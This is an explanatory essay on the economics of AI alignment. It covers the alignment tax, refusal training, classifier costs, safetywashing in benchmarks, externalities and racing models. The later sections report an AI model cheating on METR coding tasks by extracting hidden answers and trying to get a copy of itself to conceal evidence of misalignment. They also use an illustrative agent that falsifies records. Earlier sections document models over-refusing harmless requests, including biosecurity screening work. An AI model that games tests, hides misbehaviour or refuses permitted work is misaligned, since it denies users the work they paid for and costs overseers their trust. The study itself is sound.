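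The company had earlier surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. They generally disagreed with two statements: that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and that researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. One reader pointed out that these statements are extreme. Someone could reject both and still think that most alignment work costs more than it earns. The respondents also overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities.

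A better objection is that AE Studio counts the usefulness of a technique as a property of alignment. Suppose a developer has an agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. The agent could check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. The first check improves the product, while adding the second serves only safety and takes slightly longer. A technique that can serve either purpose therefore improves safety only when somebody uses it for safety.

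Much of this disagreement is about which unaligned system to compare with. AE Studio noted that the finished GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than its base model, which makes the alignment tax look negative. But a developer could also train the base model to be as helpful as possible without teaching it to refuse. Compared with that model, the tax on refusal training is probably positive, since learning to refuse some requests is unlikely to make a model better at the others.

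However, a helpful-only model might not be fit to sell. A volunteer who tested an early helpful-only version of GPT-4 found it amoral, and it once proposed targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. If no company would risk releasing such a model, comparing it with a refusal-trained one measures the performance lost to refusal training, but companies don't really have a choice between the two. The size of the loss still matters when a developer decides how much refusal training to do.

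### Larger models lost less

Early measurements suggested that the alignment tax would disappear on its own as models grew. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to align Anthropic models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters by giving them a 4,600-word prompt of invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. With the prompt, small models typically got worse at language and coding tasks, presumably because it interfered with the task, while large models performed about as well as before. Processing the prompt with every request adds to running costs, but Askell and colleagues could avoid this by training the model to behave as if the prompt were present.

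In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used RLHF to train models on two sets of human choices, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They then averaged the models' scores on seven tests of language and knowledge. Without worked examples in the tests, the training severely lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. With a few worked examples, the large models' scores stayed level, which fits OpenAI's view that RLHF mostly unlocks abilities a model already has. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already had extra training on code.

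Bai and colleagues overstated their case when they answered "an almost-categorical no" to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models. InstructGPT was more than three times the size of their largest model and still lost ground on several benchmarks, so size alone does not prevent such losses. Their seven tests also left out translation, one of the tasks on which InstructGPT got worse. And their average compares a model trained to be helpful and harmless with a raw one, so gains from the rest of the training could hide a loss from the harmlessness training. There was some sign that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained mainly on choices about one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other, although larger reward models did better with a mixture.

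### Safety training for reasoning models

Safety training again reduced performance in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained s1.1-32B, a public reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, using five passes through 1,000 examples. In one version, every example had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other version used an existing dataset, SafeChain, with long chains of reasoning about why to refuse.

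| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths), % correct | GPQA (advanced science), % correct | MATH-500, % correct | Average | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With short refusals added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

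Learning to reason had made the model much more willing to answer harmful questions. Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than before it learned to reason, probably because it had practised cutting its thinking short. SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. The SafeChain paper had reported that it could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this. Training on eight processors took ten minutes with the short refusals and 15 minutes with SafeChain, so the computing expense was small compared with the lost performance.

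The performance loss also depended on the model. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had generated the data. However, its share of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. LIMO lost eight points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly.

These figures probably overstate what a commercial developer would lose. The experiment added refusals at the end of training and included nothing to preserve the model's reasoning. It also used a broad definition of harm. One test question asked for the "f word" in Spanish, which most buyers would be happy for a model to answer. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer it but no longer got the word right.

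Other researchers have since reduced the losses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attempts to do this by shortening the reasoning in the safety examples or freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such methods still leave a slight loss.

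One of the most recent attempts claims to have eliminated it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained on safety and reasoning problems together and corrected each step of the training so that the safety part would not undo the reasoning part. If g_s is the change to the model's parameters that safety training asks for and g_r is the change that reasoning training asks for, the method replaces g_s with

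g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s·g_r) / |g_r|²] g_r

When g_s·g_r is zero or more, the two changes don't conflict, and the formula leaves g_s unchanged. When the product is negative, the formula removes the part of g_s that points against g_r. Suppose a model has two parameters, and reasoning training would change them by (1, 0) and safety training by (−0.5, 1). The product is −0.5, so the correction adds (0.5, 0) to the safety change, leaving (0, 1). Safety training still changes the second parameter but no longer moves the first against the reasoning change. The guarantee is approximate because it assumes small steps.

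On five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, a seven-billion-parameter model's average score went from 65.5 to 64.8, and a 14-billion-parameter model's went from 73.4 to 73.8. Their average safety scores rose from 44 to 93 and from 66 to 94. The small changes in reasoning scores are best read as no change, since one AIME question is worth more than three percentage points on that test. Sun and colleagues were testing their own method, and they defined the tax so that it could not fall below zero. Still, the result is much better than anything in the 2025 experiment.

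The loss in performance had shifted from reasoning to refusals. On three tests made up of harmless requests that look alarming, the original seven-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% and the safety-trained one refused 48%. When the researchers added harmless requests to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22%, and the safety score on two of the tests fell from 99 to 96. Matching safety scores suggest that the model that refused 48% is the one with almost undamaged reasoning. Ordinary users rarely ask harmless questions that look alarming, so these rates would be much lower in normal use. Still, refusing more harmless requests makes a product noticeably worse for its users, even if its reasoning scores hold up.

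Commercial models can decline hazardous requests at similar rates yet differ widely in how often they decline harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which three Claude models had to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% of the toxins, which is not clearly different, but only 7% of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined almost none of either. For a customer who wanted the sequences screened, however, declining to assess a toxin was also a failure, and it obstructed work that was itself a safety measure.

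### What classifiers cost to run

A developer can also filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers for dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution.

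The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4% in the company's tests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. That increase in costs is a serious expense for a company that spends heavily on computing.

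In January 2026 Anthropic described a replacement system that adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. A probe, which is a simple classifier, checks each exchange using numbers Claude already computes while producing an answer, so it adds almost no computation. Only the exchanges it flags go to a more powerful classifier, about 5.5% of traffic according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Because the probe doesn't refuse requests itself, the system can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms from it. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused about one harmless request in 2,000. Anthropic also reported that it resisted attacks better than the earlier system.

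The probes came out of interpretability research, so they are a good example of safety research with commercial value. But they save money only compared with a more expensive safeguard. A developer with no safeguard would also save the remaining 1% and would lose no sales to false alarms.

The figures are Anthropic's own, and some are less certain than they look. The company describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on that first system, reports that its increase in refusals on real traffic was not statistically significant. Averages over all traffic are also a poor guide to how often specialists are refused. In the same paper, the first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% of those from GPQA's much harder chemistry section. Larger classifiers made fewer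 of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so a developer can reduce refusals by using more computing power.

A developer can also release a model earlier by accepting more refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Questions on some topics, including cybersecurity, went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this rerouting on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. It also reports that developers using the API got a refusal instead unless they had set up a fallback. Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says it will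 still block some harmless uses.

Anthropic sold the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Those safeguards evidently hindered the buyers' work.

Other developers have published less about costs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper that proposes a new chip, summarises what they have disclosed. Google DeepMind also uses a probe, which passes about 8% of traffic to its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The combination performs better than Flash alone and costs roughly a fiftieth as much. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools, and says this takes significant computing power but gives no figure. This monitoring is closer to alignment in the full sense than a filter for weapons questions, because it is used to detect a model pursuing aims of its own.

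### Adding up the parts

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reviews contracts, with $100 million a year in revenue and $40 million a year in computing costs. It is considering instruction training, refusal training and a classifier like Anthropic's current one. Assume that wrongly refusing 1% of requests would lose the company $2 million a year, and that each measure delays the product by a week, costing $0.5 million. All the money figures are invented. They are in millions of dollars over the first year, and a minus sign means a gain.

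| Part of the tax | Instruction training | Refusal training | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | −8.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Extra training | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running cost | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wrongly refused requests | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Delay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | −5.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Running the classifier costs 1% of the computing bill, and it refuses 0.05% of requests. Refusal training makes the model wrongly refuse another 0.5%. The package's total tax is −$1 million, so the company could truthfully tell investors that its safety work pays for itself. The total stays negative as long as better instruction-following brings in more than $7 million. If the classifier had the cost and refusal rate of Anthropic's first one, the right-hand column would total about $11.2 million and the package would cost $8.7 million overall.

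The table leaves out lawsuits, lost reputation and harm to other people, which are the main reasons to have the two measures other than instruction training. Counting only what the table includes, the company would be $4.5 million better off without those two measures. If rivals already sold models that follow instructions, the $8 million would be the price of staying in the market and would give the company no advantage.

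The published measurements are better evidence for whether each effect in the table is positive or negative than for how large it is. Training large models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer has improved their performance overall, although developers measured this mostly with their own labellers and tests. Nobody has shown the same for training models to refuse. In the best recent result, from researchers testing their own method, reasoning ability stayed roughly the same but there were many more false refusals. Classifiers now add little overhead, but a filter that can only pass or block an answer can't improve it. Developers haven't published enough about monitoring deployed models for misaligned behaviour to show how much overhead it adds, let alone whether it improves the product.

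## Whether the safety that sells is the safety that matters

Only some safety work gives most customers a better product, and people who doubt that the market rewards safety base two arguments on this. The statistical argument is that much of what developers report as safety rises with capability. The economic argument is that a company has little reason to pay for safety when the benefit goes to outsiders, when buyers can't see it, or when rivals can copy it.

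### How much of measured safety is capability

Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how much room developers have to do this with the benchmarks, or standard tests, they use to compare models.

They started with a table that had a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering school maths, medical questions and common sense, among other things. After rescaling the columns to the same average and spread, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that differs most from one model to another:

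capability score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Each b is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by their safety benchmark results, with higher scores meaning safer models, and compared this ranking with the capability ranking using the Spearman correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

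| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Holds a conversation that a judging model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins votes from users comparing two answers | 0.62 |
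| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite the jailbreak | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids power-seeking and harm in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked capability. One of them is GPQA, the advanced science test on which reasoning models scored several points lower after safety training. Its correlation with capability was 0.78. The study counts it as a safety benchmark because researchers also use it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A developer whose new model does better on GPQA could therefore report the improvement as a gain in capability or as progress on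 supervision.

Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge track capability while tests of behaviour often don't. A model can answer questions about honesty correctly and still tell users what they want to hear. But they warned against relying on such distinctions without testing them. The bias benchmark BBQ is an example. Scores correlated with capability at 0.77 on the part where the passage contains the answer, and at −0.37 on a part where the passage leaves the answer open. According to Ren and colleagues, the benchmark's creators had included the easier first part only for contrast, yet Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure.

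The choice of formula can have the same effect. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence. If one model always states 50% confidence and is right half the time, and another always states 90% and is right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated and the first part is zero for each. The second part is 0.25 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one, so the full score makes the stronger model look better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across the chat models, the full Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on the first part alone correlated at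 0.20. A company using the full score could advertise almost every upgrade as more honest about uncertainty.

These correlations compare finished models, so they are weak evidence of what a given technique does to any one of them. All 26 chat models had already learned to follow instructions, so the study mostly leaves out the effect of RLHF, which can be large, as InstructGPT showed. Ren and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparison on base models and still found a correlation of 0.64, with some of the best base models beating many chat models. This is good evidence that capability matters a great deal for such scores, but it doesn't show that alignment training achieves little.

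They also cautioned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that models answered at random would have a correlation near zero. The caution applies to their own favourable results too, since several of them had helped build HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests used in the jailbreak tests.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether the record of an AI agent's actions is safe. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated only weakly (0.16) with its score on a general knowledge test, but a model that called every record safe would get a perfect score on that measure. R-Judge's headline measure correlated much more strongly with the knowledge score (0.76), and a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on it, higher than five of the 21 models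 tested.

### Later tests of the result

Newer studies support the main finding but not every part of it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with one another. Results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

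For bias, this partly contradicts Ren and colleagues, who had found most bias tests only weakly related to capability. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might one that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result developers report when they release a commercial model, so customers who treat it as a measure of fairness may be relying on another measure of reasoning.

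Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but neither tendency, by contrast, was closely related to capability. The weak link with capability may partly reflect how researchers score the answers. Tests that used a language model as judge tended to give similar results whatever they were supposed to measure, and one multiple-choice test of refusal gave results similar to those of other multiple-choice tests.

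Safety also doesn't seem to be a single quality that buyers can look up. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), one underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, and three abilities explained 77%. A model could lead on one of the three and do badly on another.

For models that act on a user's behalf, the evidence is thinner. Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into one capability score and compared it with the behavior of about 20 models. The score correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the sample to about 40 models, the safety correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34. The researchers called the analysis exploratory. Capability clearly correlated with task success, but the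 safety correlations shifted too much between samples to establish whether it also correlated with safety.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard as a measure of alignment.

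### What gets funded anyway

Developers will pay for better models because customers do. A safety score that rises with capability will therefore improve even at a company that doesn't care about safety, and the company can publish the improvement at no extra cost. If safety doesn't rise with capability, someone needs another reason to pay for it. When safety gets worse as capability rises, as with knowledge useful for weapons, the work needed to keep a model safe may grow with each release.

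This rule of thumb describes what happens by default, not which kinds of safety sell. Some qualities unrelated to capability have obvious buyers. A company that lets an AI agent read its email wants the agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a message, because the company would be the victim of any theft. Reducing over-refusal can also be profitable, even if greater capability alone wouldn't reduce it.

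Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to leave problems that larger models will solve and work on those that will persist. This is sensible for a charity or a government, since its money would otherwise duplicate what companies do for profit. A company that hopes to profit from alignment has nearly the opposite incentive. It will prefer safety work that also improves the product, which often means the problems that Ren and colleagues would leave to scaling.

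The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* gives three reasons why capability work gets presented as safety work. Companies want to look responsible, particularly under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. And people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. None of this requires dishonesty. A researcher on a safety team may sincerely believe that a more accurate model is safer, which is true for some risks.

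### Harm to outsiders, hidden quality and copying

The economic argument doesn't depend on benchmarks. Suppose a safety project costs a developer 10, adds 4 to its sales and prevents 50 of harm to people who are not its customers. The figures are invented. The project creates 54 of benefit for 10, but the company receives only 4 of it and would lose 6, so a company interested only in profit won't fund it. Now suppose the company has to bear 20% of the harm. The project saves it another 10, its return rises to 14, and it makes a profit of 4. In general, the company will fund the project if

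a + qH > c

where a is the added sales, H the harm prevented, q the share of that harm the company bears and c the cost. In this example the project becomes worthwhile once q passes 12%. Raising q is largely a job for liability law.

The 50 in this example is an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that predicts whether people accused of crimes will reoffend. Courts buy it, but biased predictions mainly hurt the accused, who have no say in the purchase. Some harms are also too diffuse to assign easily to one company. If AI-generated text makes people trust everything online a little less, the total loss may be large, but no single victim would have much of a claim against any one developer.

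Safety can also go unrewarded even when it would benefit the buyers themselves, because they can't tell which products have it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a safe model and 80 for an unsafe one, and the models cost 92 and 75 to supply. If buyers could distinguish them, both would sell at a profit. If they can't, and half the models on sale are safe, they will pay only the average, 90. The developer of the safe model loses 2 on each sale and leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe models remain and pay 80. Nobody sells the extra safety, even though buyers valued it at 20 and it cost 17 to supply.

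Askell and colleagues pointed out that waiting to see which systems cause accidents leaves people exposed in the meantime and is useless if the accident is irreversible. Benchmarks won't help buyers identify the safer product before accidents happen if the published safety scores mostly reflect capability, because the seller of an unsafe but capable model can publish good scores too.

Copying reduces the return further. Suppose a method costs 10 to develop and would be worth 4 to each of five companies. The industry gains 20, but the company that pays for the research and publishes it gains only 4. If the method was valuable only because it won customers from rivals, even that gain may disappear once the rivals have it too. Much of the value of RLHF went to companies that hadn't invented it. Secrecy would let the inventor keep more of the gain, but then fewer people would have safer models.

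### When companies race

Competition can reduce spending on safety even when an accident would hurt the company responsible. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

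A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues called e enmity. In a commercial setting, it is roughly how much a company loses when a competitor succeeds first. A large μ means skill affects the outcome more than cutting corners on safety does.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an additional ε chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

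se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

In this model, μ is the importance of capability relative to cutting safety in winning the race, and e is the enmity between teams. Teams take every precaution if μ divided by the product of e and the number of teams is 1 or more. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and five teams run a 60% risk. More information increases the risk in this model. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also about 67% if each team learns every team's capability.

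The model in *Racing to the Precipice* has no customers who could notice that a product is unsafe and switch to another, so it can't show whether the market would reward caution. It also assumes that all precautions slow a team down and that the race has a finish. The paper is useful for showing that even teams that would suffer from a disaster can choose to risk one, but its percentages are not forecasts.

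Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, considered what the model leaves out. Sales, reputation and the fear of lawsuits or regulation can push a company towards caution, and its leaders and employees generally don't want to hurt anyone. Being first is not always an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Drug companies also have strong reasons to hurry, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI.

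*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) in effect adds customers to a race between two developers. The developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but one that skips precautions may be found out and sell nothing. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed. Against a careful rival, it would take two-thirds of the market instead of half. With a 25% chance of exposure, its expected share would drop back to half (three-quarters of two-thirds), so it would do better to be careful if the chance were any higher. The observability problem applies here too, because customers can't do much to discipline a developer if they have little chance of discovering that it cut corners.

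More recent models let companies respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms decide how far to push capability ahead of safety, and a disaster would end the profits of both. They race when the hazard is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can persist. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats the case where firms can't easily see whether a rival has stopped. When the risk is high relative to profits, each would stop if the other did, but poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's capability increased the danger, but here it would help to know that a rival has stopped.

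Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of competition from that of the externality. In his baseline, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4% if all three kept to the pace that was best for them jointly. Competition for the commercial prize accounted for 65% of the gap and the externality for the rest. In a version with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, competition accounted for 44%. The split is only illustrative, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a strength of competition that would make labs race as fast as he had assumed. Still, it suggests that companies could keep much of their reason to hurry even if they had to pay for the harm they cause.

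Gan also found that labs would slow down if all of them published their capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead. So copying could weaken a company's reason to race for capability as well as its reason to invest in safety methods. In practice, though, labs keep much of their capability research to themselves. Gan's model, like that of Armstrong and colleagues, also gives labs no reward for satisfying customers along the way.

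### Dai's argument about product design

Dai argues that alignment work turns into product development because the companies with the most powerful models have products to sell. Many of their employees may sincerely care about preventing catastrophe, but it is hard to dispute that revenue will influence what the companies do. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation changes this somewhat, though Dai noted that only stockholders can sue the company for neglecting its public purpose.

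Dai then argued that these companies have adopted a convenient version of the problem. An AI that does what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants something bad, and people disagree about what is good. Companies mostly deal with this by training models on judgements of which answers seem helpful, honest and harmless, a method she compared to marketers' focus groups. The comparison fits RLHF well but fits Anthropic's classifiers badly, since they exist partly to block requests from paying users.

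Her next premise is that such training changes how a model sounds more than what it is. Anthropic trained Claude using, among others, a principle for choosing the response that "implies that the AI system only has desires for the good of humanity". A model could learn to imply this whatever its aims were. Ren and colleagues' results are at least consistent with her worry, since the more capable chat models they tested did better with human voters but were also more sycophantic. The premise is weaker than when she wrote, because researchers can now look for some problems inside a model instead of relying on its answers, but much of training still rewards only the answer.

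Finally, Dai expected the market to push companies to restrict their models as little as possible, much as online platforms tend to moderate only as much as their revenue requires. She concluded that making a product people will buy and preventing long-term harm are different problems, and she thought it too much of a coincidence that the main alignment methods suit the product so well.

Defenders of commercial alignment can reply that practical methods are a necessary first step, and that using them on real products shows where they fail. If developers can't get a model to summarise a contract as asked, they have little hope of getting a much more powerful one to respect intentions that nobody has fully spelled out. Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly on these grounds. Dai's position is compatible with this argument, because she didn't ask companies to stop and accepted that their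 methods might help with concrete harms.

The reply gives a good reason to begin with safety methods that improve the product, but no reason to expect a company to continue once further work stops improving it. Some evidence suggests that developers differ in how far they go. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for knowledge scores, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half for resisting jailbreaks. The comparison covered only seven companies, some with as few as three models. The results suggest that developers can make a model safer than its capability would predict, but a company might do that to please customers, to satisfy regulators or because its staff thought it was right.

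## What misbehaviour costs when a model acts on its own

Customers have most reason to pay for good behaviour when they give a model a task and stop watching. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools to edit files, send messages or make payments. A chatbot's user normally reads the answer before acting on it, so a bad answer often wastes only a few minutes, but an agent may have acted before anyone looks. The agent's buyer pays for the work, for somebody to check it and for any damage.

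### What delegation is worth

The value of handing one task to an agent is roughly

V = pv − hL − c

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, v the value of success, h the chance that it does harm, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of checking. V is also the most a buyer would pay for the agent's work on that task.

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents that match suppliers' invoices to orders and pay them. All the figures here are invented. Each agent can handle 90% of invoices correctly, saving $20 of staff time on each. When the careless agent can't handle an invoice, it falsifies the order record a fifth of the time so that the invoice appears to match, and otherwise returns the invoice to staff. The careful agent falsifies the record in one such case in 50. The careless agent therefore falsifies the records for 2% of all invoices and the careful one for 0.2%, and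 each falsification loses the company $1,000 on average. Checking an invoice properly costs $17, because the checker has to repeat most of the work, and catches 90% of the falsifications.

| Value per invoice | Careless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 18 − 20 = −$2.00 | 18 − 2 = $16.00 |
| Staff check everything | 18 − 2 − 17 = −$1.00 | 18 − 0.20 − 17 = $0.80 |

The company shouldn't use the careless agent even if it is free, but it could pay up to $16 an invoice for the careful one. The agents are equally skilled, so this difference comes entirely from how they behave when they get stuck.

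The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. At $100 per falsified invoice, the unchecked agents would be worth $16.00 and $17.80, and few buyers would pay much for the better behaviour. Greater skill can also make up for bad behaviour. If the careless agent could handle 95% of invoices, it would get stuck half as often and be worth $9. But customers are likely to give more skilled agents bigger jobs and more access, which raises L. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that rogue agents are an operational risk that grows as they gain autonomy and access to real systems.

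The buyer also has to estimate h. If the company audits 100 trial invoices, there is a 13% chance that the careless agent will have falsified none of them. The company would need to audit about 165 invoices without finding a falsification to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.8%, the break-even rate for an unchecked agent. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way after the trial as during it.

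### A model that cheated on its test

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had trouble separating skill from behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can run for ten hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

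METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. The estimate of the time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

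| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, Transformer noted, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

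For a buyer, this kind of reward hacking is a product defect, because a company that relied on the tests would pay for work the agent hadn't done.

However, the gap between 11 and 270 hours doesn't measure what the cheating would cost. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because no task in the set takes a person anywhere near 270 hours. The lower figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks even if it hadn't cheated. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far more capable than other leading models. It also warned that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

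METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A developer that trains away the cheating it can see might therefore end up with a better-behaved product or one that hides its cheating better, and customers would probably welcome either, at least at first.

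### Good behaviour as a selling point

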